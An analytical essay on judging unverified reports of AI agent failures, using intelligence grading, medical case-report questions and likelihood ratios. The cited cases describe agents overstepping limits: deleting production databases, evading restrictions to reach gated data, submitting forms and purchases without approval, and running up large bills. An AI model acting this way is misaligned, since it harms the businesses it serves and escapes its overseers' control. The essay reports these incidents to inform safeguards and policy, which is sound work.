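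American Express is the only credit card provider that offers protection against incorrect purchases by AI agents, according to Kiplinger. To handle these claims, it has to distinguish an agent's error from a customer's change of mind. Over time, it could have the best record of agents' buying mistakes. If it can also tell which card payments came from agents, it will know how many purchases they made in total.

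American Express could publish the number of claims it pays per 10,000 agent purchases without naming any customers. This figure would be more informative than any of the survey percentages. It would still leave out mistakes that nobody noticed and orders that businesses paid by invoice, and it would include some claims from customers who blamed the agent for purchases they regretted.

### Confidentiality and disclosure

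Companies have some good reasons to keep records private. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved and other details, because the organisations had asked it to and because publishing them could expose weaknesses in their systems. But it had notified each government agency involved, so people outside Anthropic can contradict its account.

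Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that because some safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, it is better to let a few outsiders see it and publish their conclusions. This is reasonable as long as the outsiders can also publish their disagreements.

Logs also contain other people's information. Removing names may not be enough to protect it, because attackers can sometimes recover sensitive details from anonymised data, as Sidhu and colleagues point out. Ezell and colleagues add that companies don't know what legal liability they might create by recording and sharing an incident. A retailer's lawyer would probably advise against sharing one.

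Yet secrecy harms everyone else who uses the same agent. Longpre and colleagues warned that flaws often carry over from one AI system to another, so a private repair at one company may leave many others exposed. Ezell and colleagues observe that developers have little incentive to share what they find, and that outsiders can't hold them accountable when all the analysis stays internal. Shops also have a strong commercial reason to hide mistakes. In one survey cited by the UK regulators, 60% of consumers said they would stop using an AI shopping agent after a single error.

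The case for disclosure is stronger for most wrong prices and orders. Once a retailer has removed names and account details, its report would not help a criminal unless the order came from a prompt injection that still works. In that case, the retailer could wait to publish the report until someone had fixed the vulnerability.

Companies that still won't publish could report in confidence to a regulator or an industry body. Ezell and colleagues suggest that the recipient could release parts of these reports or publish regular figures on trends. The retailer could then report its $5,000 order without losing customers, and other shops could learn how often the same thing happens.

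## How to weigh a report that nobody has checked

Most readers of these reports will never see a log or speak to a supplier, but they may still have to act on what they read. A shop owner who hears that an agent ran up a $50,000 bill in an hour has to decide whether to limit the shop's own agent. Intelligence officers and doctors have long had to judge unconfirmed reports, and their methods also work for reports about AI agents, with some changes.

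### Grading the source and the story separately

The Admiralty code dates from around the time of the Second World War, when Britain's Naval Intelligence Division developed it, and NATO still uses it. An analyst gives each report a letter for the source and a number for the information, judging the two independently.

The letters rate the source, from A for a history of complete reliability to E for a history of false information. F means the analyst has no basis for judging the source. The numbers rate the information itself. A 1 means independent sources confirm it, 2 that it is probably true, 3 possibly true, 4 doubtful and 5 improbable, usually because other information contradicts it. A 6 means the analyst can't judge it.

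Jeremy Crane, PocketOS's founder, had no record as a source on AI failures, so he would get an F. His claim that a single command had deleted the company's database deserves a 1, because the hosting company, Railway, confirmed it. His claim that months of bookings were gone deserves a 5, because 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that both he and Railway later said the data was back. A single credibility mark for the whole post would have been wrong for at least one of these claims.

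Mandiant's (2026) account of the runaway accounting agent might get a B2. The firm has investigated break-ins for years, though it has a shorter record on agents, and the story is plausible but unconfirmed. Radware's cautionary tale about the retailer BrightMart gets a 6. Radware's record on other subjects doesn't help, because the company never says whether the story is meant as fact.

The number depends partly on whether the report is internally consistent, which readers can check without any records. Cyera's report counts 137 damaging incidents, but the four categories in its chart add up to 138, and the text gives 65 deletions where the chart gives 69. The details of the BrightMart report fit together, since a loop that started thousands of forecasts could well have produced 4,200 orders. But an invented story is easy to make consistent, because the writer can leave out anything that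 doesn't fit.

The code works best for informants who report repeatedly. Most deployers publish one account of a failure, so nearly all of them would get an F. The code also has no grade for how a source chose its stories. A security firm that published only its most frightening true cases could earn an A while badly misleading readers about how often agents fail.

### Eight questions from medicine

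Doctors often publish reports on single patients, such as someone who fell ill after taking a new drug. In 2018, Murad and colleagues published eight questions for judging these reports. *Dengue and Acute Pancreatitis*, a review of patient cases, lists all eight. The table adapts them to AI agents.

| Subject | Question about a patient | Question about an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Does the report cover all the doctor's similar patients? | Does it cover all the company's agent failures, or one that it picked? |
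| Ascertainment | Is it clear what the patient was exposed to? | Is it clear which model, tools and permissions were involved? |
| Ascertainment | Is the outcome clear? | Do orders or invoices show the loss? |
| Causality | Did the doctor rule out other causes? | Could a thief, an employee or other software have done it? |
| Causality | Did the problem stop without the drug and return with it? | Does the agent fail again when it gets the same task? |
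| Causality | Did a larger dose have a larger effect? | Do more damaged records cause more failures? |
| Causality | Did the doctor follow the patient for long enough? | Did the publisher wait for refunds, recovered data or the final bill? |
| Reporting | Is there enough detail for other doctors to use? | Could another company recreate the failure? |

A reader who asked about follow-up would have caught the biggest mistake in the early PocketOS coverage, which appeared before the data came back. Asking about outcomes is useful for the story of the $30,000 speaking slot in Davos, because it is unclear whether anyone paid.

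Medical reviewers often drop some of the causality questions. *Volvulus of the ileal pouch–anal anastomosis*, a review of a rare bowel complication after surgery, omitted those about repetition, dose and follow-up as irrelevant to its cases. These questions are worth keeping for agent failures, because a company can rerun its agent on the same damaged record, while a doctor can't reproduce the complication in a patient. Help Net Security's account of the accounting agent doesn't mention a rerun.

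Only one of the tool's eight questions covers selection, a weakness that matters more for agents than for patients. *Immune Checkpoint Inhibitor–Associated Hemophagocytic Lymphohistiocytosis*, a review of a rare reaction to cancer drugs, rated a report "Low Concern" if it met at least four of five criteria. A report could therefore get the best rating even when nobody knew how its author had chosen the patient. That is reasonable for showing that a drug can cause a reaction, but it would be a serious mistake for a claim that agents often overspend. *Oro-facial filariasis*, a review of worm infections of the face and mouth, took a better approach. Its reviewers answered all eight questions but didn't have to base their overall judgement on the total, because some questions mattered more than others.

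None of the eight medical questions asks whether the patient exists. Radware describes BrightMart's agent, the damaged data that triggered its failure and the harm it did, so a reader who trusts the story could rate it fairly well on those questions. Readers should therefore judge the source first, as the Admiralty code requires, and then use the eight questions.

### How far one report should move the odds

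The likelihood ratio shows how much a report should change a reader's mind, which neither method does. It is how many times more probable the report is if its claim is true than if it is false. A reader multiplies the odds they gave the claim before the report by this ratio to get the new odds.

Suppose a company that sells protection for agents reports that an unnamed client's agent placed thousands of unwanted orders overnight. All the numbers here are invented. Before seeing the report, a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that one of the seller's clients had such a failure this year, or odds of 1 to 9. There is a 30% chance that the seller would publish such a story if the failure happened, and a 10% chance if it didn't, perhaps by exaggerating a smaller failure. The report is therefore three times as likely if the failure happened, which raises the odds to 3 to 9, or a probability of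 25%.

A reporter then finds the client's supplier and asks whether it received the orders. The supplier has a 60% chance of confirming the story from its own records if the story is true, and a 1% chance if it is false.

| Evidence | Chance if true | Chance if false | Ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Seller's report | 30% | 10% | 3 | 1 to 3 | 25% |
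| Supplier's confirmation | 60% | 1% | 60 | 20 to 1 | 95% |

The supplier's confirmation moves the odds twenty times as far as the seller's word, mainly because a supplier would have little reason to confirm orders it never received. If the reporter asks and the supplier doesn't confirm, the probability falls to about 12%. But a reporter who doesn't know the client's name can't find the supplier, so readers of an anonymous case study are left with a probability of 25%.

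The result also depends on what the seller would publish if nothing had happened. If the chance of a story like this were 30% whether or not the failure happened, the ratio would be 1 and readers would learn nothing from the report. This is roughly the case with BrightMart, because Radware could have written the same page even if no retailer had suffered such a failure.

### Ten retellings of one report

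If ten newsletters repeat the seller's story and their writers have read only the seller's report, the probability stays at 25%. The writers are as likely to repeat the story if it is false as if it is true, so each retelling has a ratio of 1. A reader who mistook the retellings for ten independent reports, each with a ratio of 3, would multiply the odds by 59,049, to almost 20,000 to 1 in favor of the story.

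Help Net Security and Churchill both told the story of the accounting agent, but Mandiant is the only source for it. The OECD's AI-generated summary of Anthropic's shop also adds no evidence to Anthropic's report. Railway's confirmation made Crane's post more likely to be true, but the 6.8 million views the post had within days did not.

Retellings can also introduce mistakes. At one point 6abc calls Cursor "Railway's AI code editor", although Cursor comes from a different company. In a company blog post, SureBright asks readers to imagine waking up to find that an agent has cost their shop $34,000, and then tells the PocketOS story. A hurried reader could easily remember the imagined loss as part of that story.

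A retelling can still help readers trace a story to its source. RapidFlow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* is probably about the same 11-day bill that Carpenter described. It attributes the bill to two agents that kept asking each other questions, and it names the engineer who first published the story, Teja Kusireddy. The extra details don't make the bill more likely to be real, but a reporter could contact Kusireddy to check the story.

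### When an admission is believable

When admitting a failure really does harm a company, there is good reason to believe the admission, because a company is unlikely to harm itself with a false one.

After Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's production data in 2025, the company's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "Unacceptable", according to Fortune. Replit sells that agent, so he was telling customers that his main product could destroy their work. He also announced changes that took real effort, including automatic separation of test databases from live ones. His admission is excellent evidence that the deletion happened, but weaker evidence that Replit is generally open about failures, because the customer had already made this one public.

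The agent running Anthropic's shop lost a little over $200, and the story brought Anthropic a great deal of friendly attention for less than the price of an advertisement. That doesn't show that Anthropic would be as open about an agent that had cost a client millions.

An admission also supports only the claims that damage the company making it. In 2026 Codewall, a security start-up, announced that its AI agent had broken into Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consultancy McKinsey, and could read and change a database of 46.5 million chat messages. McKinsey confirmed the weakness and fixed it within a day, but said a forensic investigation had found no unauthorised access to client data, according to The Decoder's *Codewall's AI agent hacked an AI recruiter, then impersonated Trump*. The weakness therefore almost certainly existed. McKinsey's reassurance about client data is weaker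 evidence, like the assurances that hacked companies gave Reuters. Edward Kiledjian, a security analyst, found the attack plausible but thought Codewall had not clearly distinguished being able to reach data from taking it.

The PocketOS agent's written confession doesn't count as an admission of this kind, because the agent had nothing to lose by making it.

### What a few cases can prove

One true case is enough to prove that a failure is possible. When OpenAI's Operator bought a dozen eggs without asking, it disproved any claim that its confirmation step always worked. But a single case can't show how often a failure happens. The security firm SRLabs found a company's AI assistant on the public internet with a debugging mode switched on, and used that to reach the assistant's access tokens. It acknowledged the limit of this finding by writing "One case, not a population" under the heading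 "What it does not support".

Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* points out that PocketOS was using a well-regarded model and a widely adopted tool, Cursor, which makes it harder to blame a cheap or obscure product. That gives other Cursor customers good reason to take the case seriously. It doesn't show that Cursor fails more often than its rivals, because comparing failure rates would require knowing how many people use each.

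Several cases close together look more convincing than one. Lowery (2026) draws a general conclusion in the title, *Rogue AI agents aren't flukes, they're patterns*, and the summary presents "multiple AI model breaches" as the sign of a governance gap. A sudden cluster would be real evidence that something had changed if the incidents were independent and the writer hadn't picked them for being alarming.

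Clusters of reported failures can happen by chance. Suppose 20 failures a year reach the press at random times, while agents' reliability stays the same. The average is fewer than two a month, but there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one month in the year will have four or more. A commentator writing that month could mistake the cluster for a trend.

A company can also produce a cluster of reports by choosing when to publish. On the day Lowery's article appeared, OpenAI released reports of six incidents under its new disclosure policy, and most of the cases it published that autumn dated from May or June. The autumn's news therefore reflected OpenAI's review of its records much more than a sudden change in how agents behaved. The incidents may still share a cause, but because they all come from OpenAI, that cause could be its training or internal systems rather than a defect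 in agents generally.

Some cases do share a cause. InfoQ traced one runaway bill to a credential with unrestricted rights to create cloud servers, and another, for $14,000, to long-lived access keys. PocketOS also lost its data through a key with excessive permissions. But powerful keys will turn up in most of the expensive failures that get reported, because an agent with a weak key can't do enough damage to make the news. These cases therefore can't show how often powerful keys lead to trouble. They do support the narrower conclusion that limiting the keys would have limited the damage, which engineers can confirm without statistics.

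Someone could test the general claim better by setting the rules for which cases to include before collecting any. For example, they could choose 50 companies that use agents, collect every agent failure at those companies in one month, and check whether the same fault appeared with different models and scaffolds.

### Four cases against four claims

The table grades four of the best-known cases on each of the claims that such reports usually contain.

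| Case | It happened | It happened as described | The agent caused it | It is common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend | Strong: employees bought from the shop | Fairly strong: many witnesses, but only the companies have full records | Strong for the discounts, weak on why it gave them | No evidence |
| PocketOS | Strong: the founder and the hosting company agree | Mixed: the deletion was real, but the data came back | Fairly strong, though a powerful key and an instant delete command contributed | No evidence |
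| Mandiant's accounting agent | Fair: an experienced investigator, an unnamed client | Weak: the retellings give no date, model or final bill | Fair: the number of calls suggests a loop, but nobody has published a log | No evidence |
| BrightMart | None: the chain may be invented | None | None | None |

The PocketOS report ranks above the accounting agent report on the first claim because a company with opposing interests confirmed Crane's account. It ranks higher even though Crane was an angry customer and Mandiant is a professional investigator.

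Radware comes closest to saying how often agents fail when it writes that thousands of organisations are rushing to deploy them, but it doesn't say how many have had a failure.

### Acting before anyone has checked

There is a strong case for acting on some reports before anyone has confirmed them, because checking is slow. The detailed timeline of OpenAI's Medicare breach came out about five months after the event. A company that waits for that kind of evidence runs its own agent without protection in the meantime.

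Many precautions are also cheap. InfoQ recommends short-lived credentials with narrow permissions, and rules that stop agents from starting expensive servers, so that the result is "a blocked API call" instead of a five-figure bill. Forcepoint suggests separate budgets for each key, user and team, according to TechRadar. Forcepoint researcher Jyotika Singh's explanation for why companies miss these bills is believable: security teams rarely watch cloud costs, and finance teams rarely look at how agents work. Forcepoint's advice is sensible even though the company had only simulated the problem.

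A company can also base a test on an unconfirmed report. Radware's malformed dataset would be a useful test for a purchasing agent whether or not BrightMart exists.

The best argument for discounting unchecked reports is that their publishers often profit from alarm. A company that responded to every warning would spend a lot on products and on checks that slow its agents down. It might also neglect less dramatic problems that no security firm writes about, such as slightly wrong prices.

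Old cases may also describe models that nobody uses any more. Anthropic's first shop ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, which gave discounts too readily when customers asked, but that is a poor guide to how a model released in late 2026 will behave. Faults in the set-up last longer, because a new model can still find an access key with broad permissions or receive a damaged record. An old report about a model that was easily persuaded therefore deserves less weight than one about a missing limit on what the agent could do.

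How much evidence is enough depends on the decision, and a spending limit needs very little. Suppose a limit costs a shop $100 a year in set-up and interrupted jobs, and a runaway agent would cost it $50,000. The limit is worth having if the risk is above 1 in 500 a year. If the owner thinks the seller's story has a 25% chance of being true, and that the shop's own risk would be 1 in 100 if it were, then the risk is at least 1 in 400 and the owner should set the limit. The limit should stop the agent, not just send an alert. Cohesity, a data backup company, notes that Hugging Face was monitoring its systems when an agent broke in, but the agent still completed about 17,600 actions over four and a half days before the response caught up.

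Choosing a vendor takes better evidence, because the buyer has to compare several. A report about one vendor doesn't show how the others perform, and a buyer who counts published incidents will rate the vendors that disclose the most as worse. Buyers can learn more by giving each vendor the same hundred test orders, including a few with damaged data or a forged approval. They can also use published cases to decide what else to check. After reading about the PocketOS case, for example, a buyer could ask every hosting company whether customers can undo a deletion made through its programming interface.

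Lawmakers need the most evidence before they restrict what agents may do. A ban on agents placing orders without approval would affect every business, including those whose agents rarely make mistakes, and it would be hard to reverse. To justify it, lawmakers would need to know how often agents place unauthorised orders, what those orders cost and whether people approve bad orders as readily as agents place them. A few credible but unconfirmed cases could be enough to justify a law that only required companies to keep logs and report unauthorised orders, because its purpose would be to collect the missing evidence.
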